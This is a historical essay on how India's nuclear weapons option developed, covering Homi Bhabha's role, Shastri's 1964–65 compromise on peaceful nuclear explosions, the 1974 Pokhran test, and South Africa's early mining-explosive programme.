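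The timing is harder to explain by civil needs. India had no power reactors in 1964 and no breeder that could use the plutonium. Analysts at the US State Department noticed that India's atomic energy department was changing the fuel in CIRUS about every six months. The longer uranium stays in a reactor, the more of its plutonium turns into heavier forms that make a bomb harder to design, so a state that wanted weapon-grade material would be expected to change the fuel often. The analysts accepted that research and training might also explain the short cycle. Dadabhoy says that only a bomb could explain such urgency, but this is too strong, because an optimist about breeders would also have been in a hurry. Whatever the department had intended, by the middle of 1964 India could make weapon-grade plutonium without inspection.

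### Keeping plutonium out of the IAEA's hands

Bhabha had also worked to keep India's future plutonium free of international control. An early draft of the IAEA's statute would have required states receiving the agency's help to deposit their plutonium and similar materials with it. The agency would have returned what it considered enough for peaceful work. His plan would then have depended on foreign officials in Vienna. At the 1956 negotiations in New York, he defended "the inalienable right of States to produce and hold the fissionable material" that their power programmes required.

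Bhabha's main argument was that the controls were unfair, because they would apply to countries that came to the agency for help but not to the states that already had bombs and factories. He also objected that the controls would never end. If a country used the agency's uranium to make plutonium, and then used that plutonium to make uranium-233, inspectors could follow the material through each generation. Bhabha called this an "infinite chain of control". It would have been a real burden for a three-stage programme, but it was also the only way inspectors could be sure that nobody had removed plutonium along the way.

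Bhabha found an ally in Bertrand Goldschmidt, France's representative, whose own commission was then preparing the way for a French bomb. Together they argued that natural uranium and thorium should be free of control until they were processed. The result was closer to a compromise that suited Bhabha than to the victory Mukherjee describes. Under the final statute, states could keep, under safeguards, the plutonium they needed for research and for reactors they had or were building, and the agency had a claim only on the excess. These rules did not apply to Phoenix or the Indian fuel in CIRUS, because India had not obtained either through the agency.

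Bhabha's position served the civil programme and a possible military one equally well, so we cannot tell from it which he had in mind. It also shows how much authority he had to speak for India. He had designed the programme, managed it, and negotiated the international rules that would apply to it.

### Meghnad Saha and the price of dissent

Saha was the best placed of the few Indians who knew enough physics to dispute Bhabha's plans. He had started work on India's first cyclotron, a particle accelerator, and he ran the Institute of Nuclear Physics in Calcutta. In 1948 he opposed creating an atomic energy commission because he thought India should first build up its industry and train nuclear physicists in its universities. Nehru telephoned to ask him to join the commission anyway, but he refused.

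Saha won a seat in parliament in 1952 and used it, along with his journal *Science and Culture*, to attack the programme. He complained of the commission's "do-nothingness" and said it should be looking for uranium instead of relying on thorium. He also called it the "pocket bureau" of a commercial firm, meaning the Tatas, and warned Nehru that buying American power reactors would leave India dependent on American fuel.

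Saha could still speak out, but his institute suffered for his opposition. Bhabha included nobody from it in India's delegation to the 1955 Geneva conference. Nehru had recommended several of its physicists, among them Basanti Dulal Nagchaudhuri, who had trained at Berkeley under the inventor of the cyclotron. Bhabha refused, saying that the conference concerned technology, not fundamental physics, and that he had left out his own institute's physicists as well. He also complained that Indian universities taught too little about atomic energy, yet Saha's students had trouble finding jobs in the Department of Atomic Energy, which gave young physicists a reason to study with someone else.

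Saha died in 1956, and no scientist of similar standing took his place in parliament. Raman also disliked how the government spent money on science, but he stayed off official committees and refused state funds for his own institute. Their experience is evidence that the agency could do without its critics, but neither man was mainly arguing against nuclear weapons, so it is not evidence that the agency suppressed a movement against the bomb. After Saha's death, a prime minister who doubted the department's advice would have had few Indian physicists to turn to.

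### Did Nehru and Bhabha want a weapons option from the start?

Nehru said so much about the bomb that he can be quoted on either side. His earliest statements are the most open to a military use. In 1946 he hoped that Indian scientists would use the atom constructively, but added that if India were threatened it would defend itself "by all means at her disposal". In a 1947 note on defence policy, he called it essential to develop "atomic energy for both civil and military purpose". In the 1948 debate he told the assembly that India must develop atomic energy "quite apart from war", then said that if the nation were compelled to use it for other purposes, "no pious sentiments" would stop it. Mian thinks Nehru was announcing that the military purpose would exist alongside the civil one, but he may only have been predicting what any threatened country would do.

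Nehru's public opposition to nuclear weapons hardened from the mid-1950s. In 1954 he called for a halt to nuclear tests. When he inaugurated the Trombay establishment in January 1957, he promised that India would never use atomic energy for evil purposes. He attached no conditions, because they would have made the promise worth little. A year later he said India could build a bomb in three or four years but would not. In August 1963 India was among the first countries to sign the treaty banning nuclear tests everywhere except underground.

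Stories about his private views point both ways, and most come from people who told them years later:

| Who told it | What they recalled | Points towards |
|---|---|---|
| B. K. Nehru, a diplomat and the prime minister's cousin | In 1951 Bhabha said "the old man" would not let him make a bomb | Refusal |
| Bertrand Goldschmidt | Bhabha said in 1955 that he had asked Nehru to renounce the bomb publicly, and that Nehru told him to come back when India was able to make one | An option |
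| Kenneth Nichols, an American general turned reactor salesman | In 1960 Bhabha said he could build a bomb in about a year, and Nehru replied, "don't do it until I tell you to" | An option under Nehru's control |

Dadabhoy also repeats a story that President Kennedy offered in 1961 to help India test a nuclear device and Nehru declined. The story reached print through a retired diplomat, who heard it from the son of one of Nehru's advisers. A State Department official did propose something similar that September, but Secretary of State Dean Rusk rejected the idea. Either the offer came through another channel or the story was exaggerated as people repeated it.

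The evidence on whether Bhabha wanted nuclear weapons is just as mixed. Raja Ramanna, whom Bhabha hired in 1949, recalled that he wanted India to "have the capability" first and talk about non-violence afterwards, according to Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Dr. Homi Jehangir Bhabha*. Dadabhoy reports that in early 1958 Bhabha confided to the British physicist Patrick Blackett that he hoped to develop nuclear weapons. In Goldschmidt's story, however, Bhabha was the one who wanted to renounce them. John Cockcroft, who ran Britain's atomic research and knew Bhabha well, found him "somewhat ambivalent". Leslie and Chowdhury (2019) use the same word in *Bhabha's legacy*, though they think weapons were "more than an afterthought" when he planned Trombay.

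Bhabha's choice of power stations also fits poorly with a single-minded pursuit of the bomb. France offered gas-cooled reactors for a site at Tarapur, north of Bombay, that would run on natural uranium without safeguards. In 1963 Bhabha instead accepted American light-water reactors, with American fuel and inspections, because the United States would lend India about $80 million on generous terms. He told a French minister that he preferred whichever reactor he "did not have to pay for". The American reactors' plutonium would be less suitable for weapons than what CIRUS made, though still usable, as the physicist M. V. Ramana points out in his 2022 review of *Ploughshares and Swords*. Since Bhabha already had CIRUS, he could accept safeguards at Tarapur and still have a source of plutonium for weapons.

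The evidence supports an early wish for a weapons option much better than an early decision to build a weapon. The best evidence is what Nehru wrote and said in 1946–48, before CIRUS, Phoenix and China's bomb programme, and before anyone could know how India's programme would turn out. Bhabha therefore did not have to persuade him that atomic energy had military uses. Instead, Bhabha influenced how India pursued the option. He chose a route through plutonium, kept its most sensitive parts free of inspectors, and told Nehru how close India was to a bomb. He was already overstating how close it was. Perkovich calculates that even on the most optimistic assumptions India could not have built one before 1963, two years later than Bhabha had suggested to Nichols.

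The war with China brought Bhabha closer to military policy. In November 1962 Nehru appointed him to a new National Defence Council, alongside former army chiefs and senior ministers. But Nehru still decided what the department could do with its plutonium. Nehru died on 27 May 1964, the month Phoenix began work. His successor, Lal Bahadur Shastri, opposed nuclear weapons on moral grounds. He inherited an agency whose leader had answered only to Nehru for sixteen years.

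## Bhabha's campaign after China's test: cost estimates, publicity and a compromise, 1964–1966

On 4 October 1964 Homi Bhabha declared that India could make an atomic bomb within 18 months of deciding to do so. Abraham and Ramana count this claim among the pressures that led Lal Bahadur Shastri, prime minister for only four months, to approve work on a nuclear explosive. Bhabha spoke 12 days before China's first test on 16 October, though most governments already expected one soon.

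Bhabha had been estimating for years how long it would take to build a bomb. In 1960 he told Nehru he would need about a year, and in February 1961 he said "about two years I suppose". In February 1965 he repeated his estimate of 18 months to George Ball, the US under secretary of state, and added that an American blueprint would cut it to six months.

Bhabha's 18-month timetable fell within the range of an American intelligence estimate, issued on the day of China's test, that India would need one to three years. But according to Nuclear Weapon Archive's *India's Nuclear Weapons Program* (2001), the Phoenix reprocessing plant ran so badly that India did not have enough plutonium for a single device until about 1969. Bhabha also had no team designing a bomb until April 1965. Raja Ramanna, who led that team, later said he doubted the timetable had ever been possible. Even so, Mukherjee cites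 a newspaper poll in which the country's elite took it for granted.

### The radio talk

Shastri responded to the Chinese test by repeating that India would not build a bomb. Eight days after the test, on United Nations Day, All India Radio broadcast a talk by Bhabha on disarmament, archived as *Bhabha Speech on Nuclear Disarmament United Nation's Day* (1964). He complained that neither the United Nations nor the great powers had done enough for countries that could make nuclear weapons and had chosen not to. But he also said that such weapons, in adequate numbers, gave a state "a deterrent power against attack from a much stronger State", and he told listeners what they would cost.

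Bhabha said that fifty atomic bombs would cost less than 10 crore rupees (100 million rupees, or about $21 million). Fifty hydrogen bombs of two megatons each would cost about 15 crore, or $31.5 million. He called these sums small compared with many countries' military budgets.

Listeners could have taken the talk as a warning to the great powers that countries like India would not hold back forever, or as an argument for an Indian bomb, but Indian politicians mostly remembered its cost estimates.

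### What fifty bombs would have cost

Bhabha's price works out at less than $420,000 for each atomic bomb and about $630,000 for each hydrogen bomb. He took his figures from an American paper, presented in Geneva that September, on Plowshare, a US programme that studied nuclear explosions for civil engineering. The paper gave a price of $350,000 for a ten-kiloton device and $600,000 for a two-megaton device. Fifty of each would cost $17.5 million and $30 million respectively, so Bhabha had added only a modest margin.

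The American prices were for extra devices from an industry that had cost tens of billions of dollars and already made tens of thousands of weapons. Sagan points out that Bhabha's total excluded the reactors, the plants to separate the plutonium and the cost of taking scientists away from development projects. Sarabhai, Bhabha's successor, made the same objection. Ramanna recalled him saying that anyone could ask the price of two yards of cloth, but nobody could produce them without a loom or a mill (Ji 2021, *Unfriendly guardians*).

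India already had the CIRUS reactor and the Phoenix reprocessing plant, and analysts at the US State Department noted in 1964 that it had therefore met most of the capital cost of a small weapons programme. It was reasonable to count only the additional spending when estimating the cost of the first one or two bombs.

This reasoning fails for a stockpile of fifty bombs. At about six kilograms of plutonium each, the amount in the Nagasaki bomb, fifty bombs would have needed about 300 kilograms. CIRUS could make at most about 15 kilograms a year, so producing that much would have taken at least twenty years, or ten if each bomb used half as much plutonium. To build the stockpile faster, India would have needed more reactors and probably more reprocessing capacity, and Bhabha had left out those costs.

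He had also left out the means of delivering the bombs. In 1966 a panel appointed by Lord Chalfont, a British minister, concluded that India could not soon afford long-range bombers or missiles. India's British-made Canberra aircraft could reach Chinese cities only if tankers refuelled them in flight.

Other published estimates differ partly because they cover different things:

| Estimate | What the money would buy | Amount |
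|---|---|---|
| Bhabha, radio talk, October 1964 | 50 atomic bombs | Under $21 million |
| Shastri, according to Sagan | An arsenal of unstated size | $42–84 million |
| Shastri, according to Mukherjee | One bomb | $85–105 million |
| An American scientist, according to Mukherjee | The first year of a programme | Over $70 million |
| Bhabha to an American adviser, January 1965 | Making and testing one crude device | About $10 million |
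| Bhabha, early 1965, in British records | One test | £3–6 million ($8.4–16.7 million) |
| Chalfont's panel, 1966 | One test | £1 million ($2.8 million) |

It is therefore hard to say how far apart Bhabha's and Shastri's estimates were. If Shastri's $42–84 million was for fifty bombs, his cost per bomb was two to four times Bhabha's. If Mukherjee is right that Shastri was pricing a single bomb, after consulting British experts, his figure was at least 200 times Bhabha's. The two men may have been estimating different things, since the price of a single bomb would have to include much of the cost of starting a programme.

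The last three rows come from the historian Jayita Sarkar's *Ploughshares and Swords* (2022), an archival study of India's nuclear programme. They show that Bhabha was more cautious when he spoke to foreigners. Three months after the broadcast, he told Jerome Wiesner, a former science adviser to President Kennedy, that one crude device would cost about $10 million, nearly half the price he had given Indian listeners for fifty. His private estimates for a test were also higher than that of the British panel, which considered the extra expense negligible compared with what India had already invested.

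Bhabha's radio talk was misleading, even if every figure in it matched the American paper, because the figures assumed an existing nuclear industry. He had not hidden their source, and he later admitted in public that this assumption made them too low. But he had spent a decade building reactors and a reprocessing plant, and it is hard to believe that he overlooked their cost.

The low price mattered because Shastri opposed the bomb partly on economic grounds. If Bhabha was right, it was hard to argue that India could not afford the bomb. Ten crore rupees was about 1 per cent of a defence budget of roughly 1,000 crore, and less than half of what the atomic energy department had received for 1963–64.

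### Shastri and his party

Shastri faced his first challenge in early November, when the ruling Congress party's national committee met at Guntur in southern India. According to Sarkar, most speakers on foreign policy wanted India to make the bomb. *Indian Bomb?* (1964), in the New Zealand newspaper Press, reported that several members proposed amendments reserving the right to make nuclear weapons if circumstances forced India to, and that one suggested a referendum.

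Shastri replied that the party could not discuss making bombs beneath pictures of Gandhi and Nehru. The committee passed a resolution in favour of using atomic energy only for peaceful purposes. India Environment Portal's *Shastri gets his way on nuclear policy* credits his success partly to the support of Morarji Desai and Krishna Menon, two party leaders who intensely disliked each other. Desai had argued that the defence budget was already causing hardship.

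Opinion was still moving in favour of a bomb. The commandant of India's National Defence College told the Australian envoy, James Plimsoll, that 25 per cent of his staff and students had favoured an Indian bomb when they debated it the day after China's test, and 75 per cent when they debated it again in November. *Savingram from Plimsoll to Department of External Affairs* (Plimsoll, 1964) also records the commandant's view that the main argument against a bomb was the cost and complexity of delivering it. The college was a small group. Its members had also heard much besides Bhabha's talk in those weeks, so the change cannot be credited to him alone.

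On 27 November the Jana Sangh, a Hindu nationalist party, introduced a motion in the lower house of parliament calling for India to manufacture nuclear weapons. Supporters of the motion cited Bhabha's cost estimates against the prime minister, who answered that the estimates were based on American conditions and did not apply to India. K. A. Nambiar, a Communist who had visited Trombay, said India was producing only a few kilograms of plutonium, enough for two very small bombs. He asked whether a country that was going into debt to import food would be stronger for having such bombs.

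Some politicians do not fit Sarkar's description of the right as favouring the bomb and the left as opposing it. Kapur Singh of the free-market Swatantra party said India should have nuclear weapons even if its people had to live on one meal a day. Minoo Masani, another opposition politician of the free-market right, had already rejected them in a press statement, *For Favour of Publication* (1964), arguing that India could not outmatch China without taking money from farming and industry. Mukherjee says that on the left, the Samyukta Socialists joined the Jana Sangh in using Bhabha's figures.

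Some members also objected to Bhabha's part in the argument. One Communist asked Shastri to keep Bhabha, an official in the prime minister's ministry, from making statements that caused such trouble. N. G. Ranga of Swatantra wanted scientists to speak to the government before they spoke to the press. Shastri did not criticise Bhabha by name. He needed Bhabha's expertise, and since Saha's death nobody of equal standing could correct the figures in public.

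### The compromise

The house rejected the motion, but in the same debate Shastri changed his position. He said that he had just met Bhabha and that Bhabha wanted India to develop "nuclear devices" for peaceful purposes. Shastri now agreed, and spoke of using them to dig big tunnels and clear mountains. He did not say whether work had begun. The *Times of India* reported the next day that he had held firm against the bomb.

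This was true of weapons, but he had accepted research on peaceful nuclear explosions, whose devices could equally serve as bombs. The CIA saw this as a political compromise. Opponents of the bomb could say that India's policy had not changed, while supporters could expect that weapons development would not lose the coming year.

Bhabha was not the only person putting pressure on Shastri. Nuclear Weapon Archive reports that a bare majority of Congress members of parliament favoured a weapons programme. Mukherjee, following Perkovich, describes a six-hour discussion after which all the cabinet ministers except Shastri and two others supported one. Senior colleagues also thought Shastri had handled a food crisis weakly. But by Shastri's own account, the plan to develop nuclear explosives for engineering came from Bhabha. It gave Shastri a way to satisfy his party without openly giving up his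 principles. In return, Bhabha stopped his public campaign and withdrew his cost figures.

In April 1965 Shastri formally approved a small secret project, the Study of Nuclear Explosions for Peaceful Purposes, and Bhabha put Ramanna in charge. According to Sagan, the aim was to be able to set off an explosion within six months of a political decision. Almost none of the agreement was written down, and people who worked for Bhabha later gave conflicting accounts of it. T. S. Murthy, a young Indian then training at a French nuclear laboratory, recalled Bhabha saying that spring that Shastri had approved a test and that he was looking for a site. Homi Sethna, a senior colleague, recalled that during the war with Pakistan that September Shastri allowed development but told Bhabha not to test without cabinet clearance. Sethna's account is more consistent with Shastri's public statements.

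Bhabha had meanwhile looked for American help. After his talk with Ball in February, US officials recorded a request for a Plowshare device. In April the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission noted that Bhabha had asked whether America would supply a moderate amount of plutonium for research. These requests suggest that he was less sure of his 18-month estimate, and of Phoenix, than he had sounded on the radio. Ji notes Perkovich's suggestion that Bhabha may not have told Shastri, the prime minister, about the approach.

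### What Bhabha had told Nehru

Documents released from Indian archives make it harder to describe Bhabha as a campaigner for the bomb. The Wilson Center's *Hawks and Doves*, a commentary on these documents, suggests that he may even have been a "dove". In 1960 he advised Nehru that India should make its own plutonium and use it "entirely for peaceful purposes, but not convert it into bombs". He later told Nehru that a Chinese test would have "no military significance" and that even a few Chinese bombs would make little difference, because he did not expect the United States and the Soviet Union to let China threaten India with them. He also urged him to sign the 1963 test ban treaty at once.

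The clearest denial came on 13 April 1964, six months before the radio talk, after a British newspaper reported that India's atomic scientists wanted permission to build a bomb. In *Note, Homi Bhabha to Shri Lal Bahadur Shastri* (1964), Bhabha told Shastri, then a minister who dealt with atomic energy, that the report was false. He wrote that no paper proposing atomic weapons had gone to Shastri or Nehru, or come before the Atomic Energy Commission.

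The letters predate the campaign, but they are limited as evidence. Bhabha was writing to a prime minister who publicly opposed the bomb, so he had reason to sound moderate. In the April letter he denied that a written proposal existed, but he and Nehru had settled much of their business in private meetings. Nuclear Weapon Archive reports that in January 1962 he set up a secret group to study how materials behave under extreme pressure, which bomb designers need to know. It also reports that after the 1962 war he asked Nehru to allow a nuclear test in Ladakh, near the Chinese border. If he made that request, the April letter was misleading about his wishes, though accurate that no written proposal existed.

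Bhabha set aside his caution once in his letters. He agreed with the American journalist Edgar Snow that a Chinese test would have a psychological and political effect, and told Nehru that India had to be ready to counter it. The only way, he wrote, was to show that "we are in a position to do so within a few months afterwards". If China went on to produce nuclear weapons regularly, India would need a "minimum nuclear deterrent".

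### Diplomats who argued without him

The most thorough surviving case for an Indian bomb is *India and the Chinese Bomb* (1964), written at the Ministry of External Affairs by K. R. Narayanan, the director of its China division and later India's president. He finished it just before the debate of 27 November. He thought China's bomb mattered politically long before China could deliver it. He expected it to make India's neighbours more deferential to China, weaken India's position in the border dispute and persuade Indians that the Communist system worked better than their own.

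Narayanan considered whether India should accept China's terms, rely on American protection, campaign for disarmament or build its own nuclear weapons. He rejected the first three. He thought American protection would end India's policy of staying out of Cold War alliances, and he doubted that the United States would risk nuclear war over a Himalayan border. He judged disarmament too distant to help. A country as great as India, he wrote, should not "dwindle by consent into an international protectorate".

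Narayanan granted that the economic objection had "some obvious validity", but he answered that China had started from a similar economic base and that India had already paid for reactors and trained staff. Missiles or aircraft that could reach China's distant cities would be enormously expensive, but he expected India to be able to afford them later. He did not mention Bhabha or his cost estimates. Narayanan's reasons were security and national standing, reasons that did not have to come from an atomic agency.

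Other officials disagreed. In *China's Bomb and Its Consequences on her Nuclear and Political Strategy* (1964), sent from Peking three days after the test, the diplomat J. S. Mehta stressed how little anyone knew about China's means of delivery. He advised India to keep its disarmament policy and modest conventional forces. According to a defence ministry note of August 1965, the chiefs of staff saw the Chinese bomb as a long-term danger but were mainly concerned with conventional weapons. Bhabha therefore lacked the strong military sponsor that Sagan's model predicts.

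Another official in the China division lent Narayanan's paper to the US embassy in December 1964. He told an American diplomat that it had won many supporters at the lower and middle levels of the ministry but had been "rejected at the top". Joshi (2017) adds in *Waiting for the Bomb* that Narayanan submitted the paper again in 1970, which supports the official's account of the rejection. Bhabha's proposal influenced the government, but this well-argued paper from a diplomat did not.

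Joshi also thinks that Bhabha had quietly lengthened his timetable to five years by March 1965. Joshi relies on a note by Shastri's secretary, L. K. Jha, who reported Bhabha as saying that only two or three countries, the most important being India, could make a bomb "in less than five years". Bhabha's earlier estimate of eighteen months is consistent with that statement, so the note does not show that he had changed it.

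### An option or an arsenal?

The evidence best fits the view that Bhabha wanted a weapons option throughout and began to campaign for it publicly in October 1964. He had recommended to Nehru that India be ready to carry out an explosion within a few months of China's, which is very close to the six-month readiness that Shastri allowed him in 1965. His goal seems to have changed much less than his methods. Under Nehru he could make his case in private, but Shastri was new, opposed nuclear explosions of any kind and had no long friendship with him, so Bhabha had more reason to appeal to the public.

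The letters that discount the Chinese threat also contain advice on readiness, which has to be ignored to call Bhabha a dove. The view that he lobbied for an arsenal from the beginning rests mainly on stories other people told later, and it requires assuming that he misled Nehru and Shastri in writing.

The fifty bombs are the hardest detail to reconcile with the view that Bhabha wanted only the option to build weapons. He may have wanted a stockpile once China had tested, or he may have named a large number to make a small explosives project look moderate. His later conduct slightly favours the idea that the number was a tactic, since he ended his campaign when he got the project and seemed satisfied with it after the 1965 war. But he may have accepted the project as a first step towards a stockpile.

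Without Bhabha, India would still have argued about the bomb, since the Jana Sangh, much of Congress and diplomats such as Narayanan had their own reasons to want one. But Shastri had resisted his party at Guntur, and his foreign ministry's leaders had rejected the case for weapons. Shastri would probably not have approved work on explosives in 1964–65 if the head of the atomic agency had advised against it, or had told him fifty bombs would require new reactors and many years. Ramanna and Sethna believed that Bhabha's pressure had changed Shastri's mind, though both had worked for Bhabha.

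The agreement was largely personal between Shastri and Bhabha, so it did not last long after they died. Shastri died on 11 January 1966, Bhabha was killed in an air crash on 24 January, and by June Sarabhai had ordered the explosives study to stop.

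## Peaceful nuclear explosions as a step towards weapons: India and South Africa

When Vikram Sarabhai stopped India's explosives project in June 1966, its official purpose was still civil engineering. A peaceful nuclear explosion (PNE) is a nuclear explosion declared to be for civil work such as mining or excavation. In the 1960s engineers in the American Plowshare programme hoped to dig canals and harbours this way. A shallow explosion throws out earth and leaves a crater, while a deeper one cracks the surrounding rock, which can make ore easier to mine or let oil and gas flow to a well. The Soviet Union pursued PNEs on a large scale in the 1970s, but the idea has since lost nearly all its supporters, partly because the explosions leave radioactive material behind.

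### Why a peaceful explosive is almost a bomb

A PNE and a bomb use the same materials, and both have to bring the material together, or compress it, fast enough to produce a runaway chain reaction. Nuclear Weapon Archive quotes a saying among specialists that the difference between the two is the tail fins. When South Africa described a test it was preparing in 1977 as peaceful, one of the governments that objected replied that nobody could distinguish such an explosion from a military test (Horton 1999, *Out of (South) Africa*, a study for the US Air Force).

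The saying exaggerates a little. A mining explosive has to fit down a shaft and should leave as little radioactivity as possible. A bomb has to fit an aircraft or missile, survive the flight, and explode on command but never by accident. These are problems of engineering more than physics, but they can take years to solve. The chronology *South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* (Barletta and Ellington, 1999) dates South Africa's first full-scale device to 1977 and its first fully qualified bomb to 1987.

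States that join the NPT without nuclear weapons promise not to make any nuclear explosive, including PNEs. In return, the nuclear powers were supposed to offer them the benefits of peaceful explosions. But India voted against the treaty at the United Nations in June 1968, and South Africa joined only in 1991, so neither had given up the right to build a PNE.

The peaceful label was also useful at home. A prime minister who approves a bomb has to consider whom it would deter, which service would carry it and what the aircraft or missiles would cost. A mining explosive raises none of these questions. The atomic agency can keep the work to itself, the defence ministry has no obvious reason to take part, and the government can go on calling its programme peaceful. This mattered especially for India, which had promised Canada to use the CIRUS reactor only for peaceful purposes. Yet by the time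 the agency finishes, the country has a working design, a team that can build it and perhaps a test site, which together provide most of a weapons option without any minister having had to ask for one.

### Sarabhai's halt

Sarabhai, a physicist and the founder of India's space programme, came from a rich and politically influential family. He was a pacifist and a follower of Mahatma Gandhi. At a press conference on 1 June 1966, a few days after his appointment became public, he argued that a bomb without a complete defence system would be a "paper tiger". He then ordered the explosives group to stop work and had its papers confiscated. In Nuclear Weapon Archive's view, this was his own decision, and he may not even have consulted Indira Gandhi, who had become prime minister in January.

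The threat from China was growing at the time. China carried out its third test, which used thermonuclear material, on 9 May, and the lower house of India's parliament debated it the next day. According to Ji, the government also asked the military for its views, and the officers were still generally unenthusiastic about an Indian bomb, partly because of its cost. The change of chairman therefore explains the halt much better than a change in the threat.

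But by late 1967, less than eighteen months after the halt, scientists at Trombay were working on explosives again, and they continued until the test in 1974. It is unclear whether government policy had changed or whether Sarabhai approved. Either his staff were working against him or he was less firmly opposed than his public statements suggested. Gandhi had at first shared Sarabhai's view of nuclear weapons, but she became more interested in a PNE as she gained experience.

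After Sarabhai died in December 1971, the scientists who wanted a bomb could lobby Indira Gandhi without a chairman who publicly opposed one. According to Sagan, they also allied with India's defence laboratories because they needed technical help. A plutonium device works by implosion, in which shaped blocks of ordinary explosive, called lenses, squeeze a ball of plutonium evenly from all sides. The defence laboratories knew how to make these lenses. The laboratories' head, Basanti Dulal Nagchaudhuri, was one of the physicists whom Homi Bhabha had kept out of India's delegation to Geneva in 1955. The alliance gave Raja Ramanna and his colleagues support inside the defence ministry from other civilian scientists rather than officers, much as Abraham's idea of a strategic enclave would suggest.

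### Indira Gandhi's decision

India exploded its device under the Rajasthan desert at Pokhran on 18 May 1974. Gandhi had approved the test after secret meetings with a few personal advisers and scientists. She asked no questions at the critical meetings early that year and did not explain her decision, so even scientists who had pressed for the test later admitted they could not know her reasons. She afterwards called India a "nuclear country, not a nuclear weapons country" (quoted in Reyes 2023, *Review—Ploughshares and Swords*).

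Sagan argues that domestic politics mattered more than security, and he first points to the people Gandhi left out. Nobody asked the armed services how a nuclear weapon would affect their plans. The defence minister reportedly learned of the final decision ten days before the explosion, and the foreign minister had 48 hours' notice. K. B. Lall, a former defence secretary, later said that there would have been some discussion if it had been a defence project.

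Sagan also thinks the government acted in haste. It had no systematic programme of further tests, for weapons or for engineering, and it was unprepared when Canada immediately ended its nuclear aid.

Finally, he points to Gandhi's political troubles. Her support had fallen to a record low in late 1973 and early 1974, during a severe recession and large riots. In June 1974 the Indian Institute of Public Opinion found that 91 per cent of literate adults knew about the explosion, and that 90 per cent of those who knew felt personally proud of it. Support for Gandhi rose by a third in a month. She denied domestic motives but conceded that the test "would have been useful for elections".

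Documents that became available later support part of this argument. *The Imagined Arsenal* (Joshi, 2015) draws on the papers of two of Gandhi's closest advisers. In early 1973 the government set up a committee of its most senior defence, finance and foreign policy officials to plan military spending for 1974–79. The committee regarded Pakistan, with help from China, as the main threat. It did not expect a Chinese invasion or find a Chinese nuclear attack credible. The military chiefs took a similar view in a new assessment around the time of the test.

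Joshi also found no programme to build a bomber or missile that could carry the device. After the explosion, the finance ministry wanted to count the device as a nuclear deterrent, but the defence ministry objected that India had no programme to turn it into a weapon. The two ministries could hardly have disagreed about this if the prime minister had told them what the test was for.

This is good evidence that India did not test in response to an urgent military threat, but weaker evidence that Gandhi approved the test to win votes. The poll shows that she gained support, but it does not establish her motive. The institute that conducted it also credited her concurrent crackdown on striking railway workers. Her unpopularity in 1974 might explain why she agreed to a test that spring, but it cannot explain why she had a device to test, because scientists had been developing it since 1967.

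The small circle of advisers also has more than one possible explanation. Indian prime ministers had kept atomic matters from their ministers since 1948, whatever the purpose of the work, and a leader who feared foreign pressure would have wanted secrecy too. Sarkar explains the lack of a clear military plan differently. She argues that the programme's leaders deliberately developed technology with both civil and military uses, and kept its purpose ambiguous, because they wanted freedom of action. A government with that aim might well test a device and put off building missiles.

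The scientists' role is easier to establish. They restarted the work, found the partners they needed and recommended the test. Gandhi might eventually have asked for a nuclear device without them, but there is no sign that she asked for one before they offered it. The scientists therefore probably had the most influence over whether India built a device, and Gandhi over whether and when to explode it.

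### Twenty-four years without another test

India did not test again until 1998, which suggests that the atomic agency did not control policy. Designers learn a great deal from each explosion, so an agency in control should have carried out more of them. According to George Perkovich's history, Ramanna and V. S. Arunachalam, who by then headed the defence laboratories, persuaded Gandhi to approve another test in the early 1980s, but she soon withdrew her approval. In 1995 the government of P. V. Narasimha Rao prepared for a test, then called it off after American satellites detected the preparations and the United States objected.

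The scientists remained active during these years. India moved towards usable weapons in the 1980s. Yogesh Joshi and Rohan Mukherjee attribute this to Pakistan's nuclear programme, according to *The Cost of Restraint*, a 2026 India's World summary of their research. The security model therefore fits the building of an arsenal better than it fits the 1974 test.

On 11 and 13 May 1998 India exploded five devices and dropped the claim that its explosions were peaceful. Ramanna had admitted in 1997 that the 1974 device was a bomb. The atomic agency and the defence laboratories carried out the 1998 tests together, but Atal Bihari Vajpayee, who authorised them less than two months after becoming prime minister, did not need much persuading. He had been a rising member of the Jana Sangh when it called for an Indian bomb in 1964, and he now led its successor, the Bharatiya Janata Party.

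Much less is known about what the scientists asked for between 1974 and 1998 than about Bhabha's campaign, and much of the evidence comes from interviews and memoirs. They may well have pressed for tests more often than anyone has recorded. If so, their failure to get one is even more striking. They had the plutonium, a proven design and powerful allies, but they still had to wait for a prime minister who wanted to test and was willing to accept the foreign reaction.

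### South Africa's mining explosive

South Africa had a better civil case for PNEs than India did, because mining dominated its economy. It had plenty of uranium, mostly as a by-product of other mining. It had sold about 40,000 tons of uranium oxide to the United States, which in turn trained more than ninety South African scientists and technicians. In 1969 the Atomic Energy Board had encouraging laboratory results with its own method of enriching uranium, and in 1970 the prime minister, John Vorster, announced that South Africa would develop the method for peaceful purposes.

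The board set up a committee on PNEs in 1969, and in March 1971 the minister of mines, Carl de Wet, authorised research on an explosive device. The next year a small team began work at Somchem, a propellant and ammunition plant near Cape Town, because the board's research centre at Pelindaba lacked suitable facilities. The team chose a gun-type design like that of the Hiroshima bomb, in which a charge fires one piece of highly enriched uranium into another. The design uses uranium inefficiently but is simple enough to be relied on without a nuclear test. In May 1974 the team tested a scale model with a projectile that contained no nuclear material. Later that year the board reported that it could build a nuclear explosive, and Vorster approved developing one and building a test site in the Kalahari desert.

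Stumpf (1995), who headed the board's successor, maintains that all this was for civil use until about 1977. Sagan largely accepts this account of the programme's origins, noting that nobody consulted the armed forces about the design and that the first device was too large for an aircraft to carry. In his view, the nuclear and mining industries promoted the project for its uses in mining and to raise their standing among foreign scientists. Visitors in the 1970s found the board's scientists proud of their work and, in Horton's words, "wanting to show the world what South Africa can do".

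The device's size is weaker evidence of its purpose than it seems. *A Technical Retrospective of the Former South African Nuclear Weapon Programme* (Kelley, 2020) describes an early version with two metres of naval gun barrel and a projectile of about 50 kilograms. Kelley, an American weapons engineer who examined the designs for the IAEA in 1993, considers the device large even for a mining explosive. It may have been a crude first attempt that suited neither mining nor military use.

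The limited supply of uranium also counts against the civil explanation. The board's second device used 55 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Horton puts the pilot enrichment plant's lifetime output at about 550 kilograms, enough for roughly ten such devices. A mining company could have done little with one explosion every year or two. The planners of 1971 could not have known how much the plant would produce, and they may have hoped for larger plants or better designs, but a programme on this scale was much more useful for a demonstration or a small arsenal than for mining.

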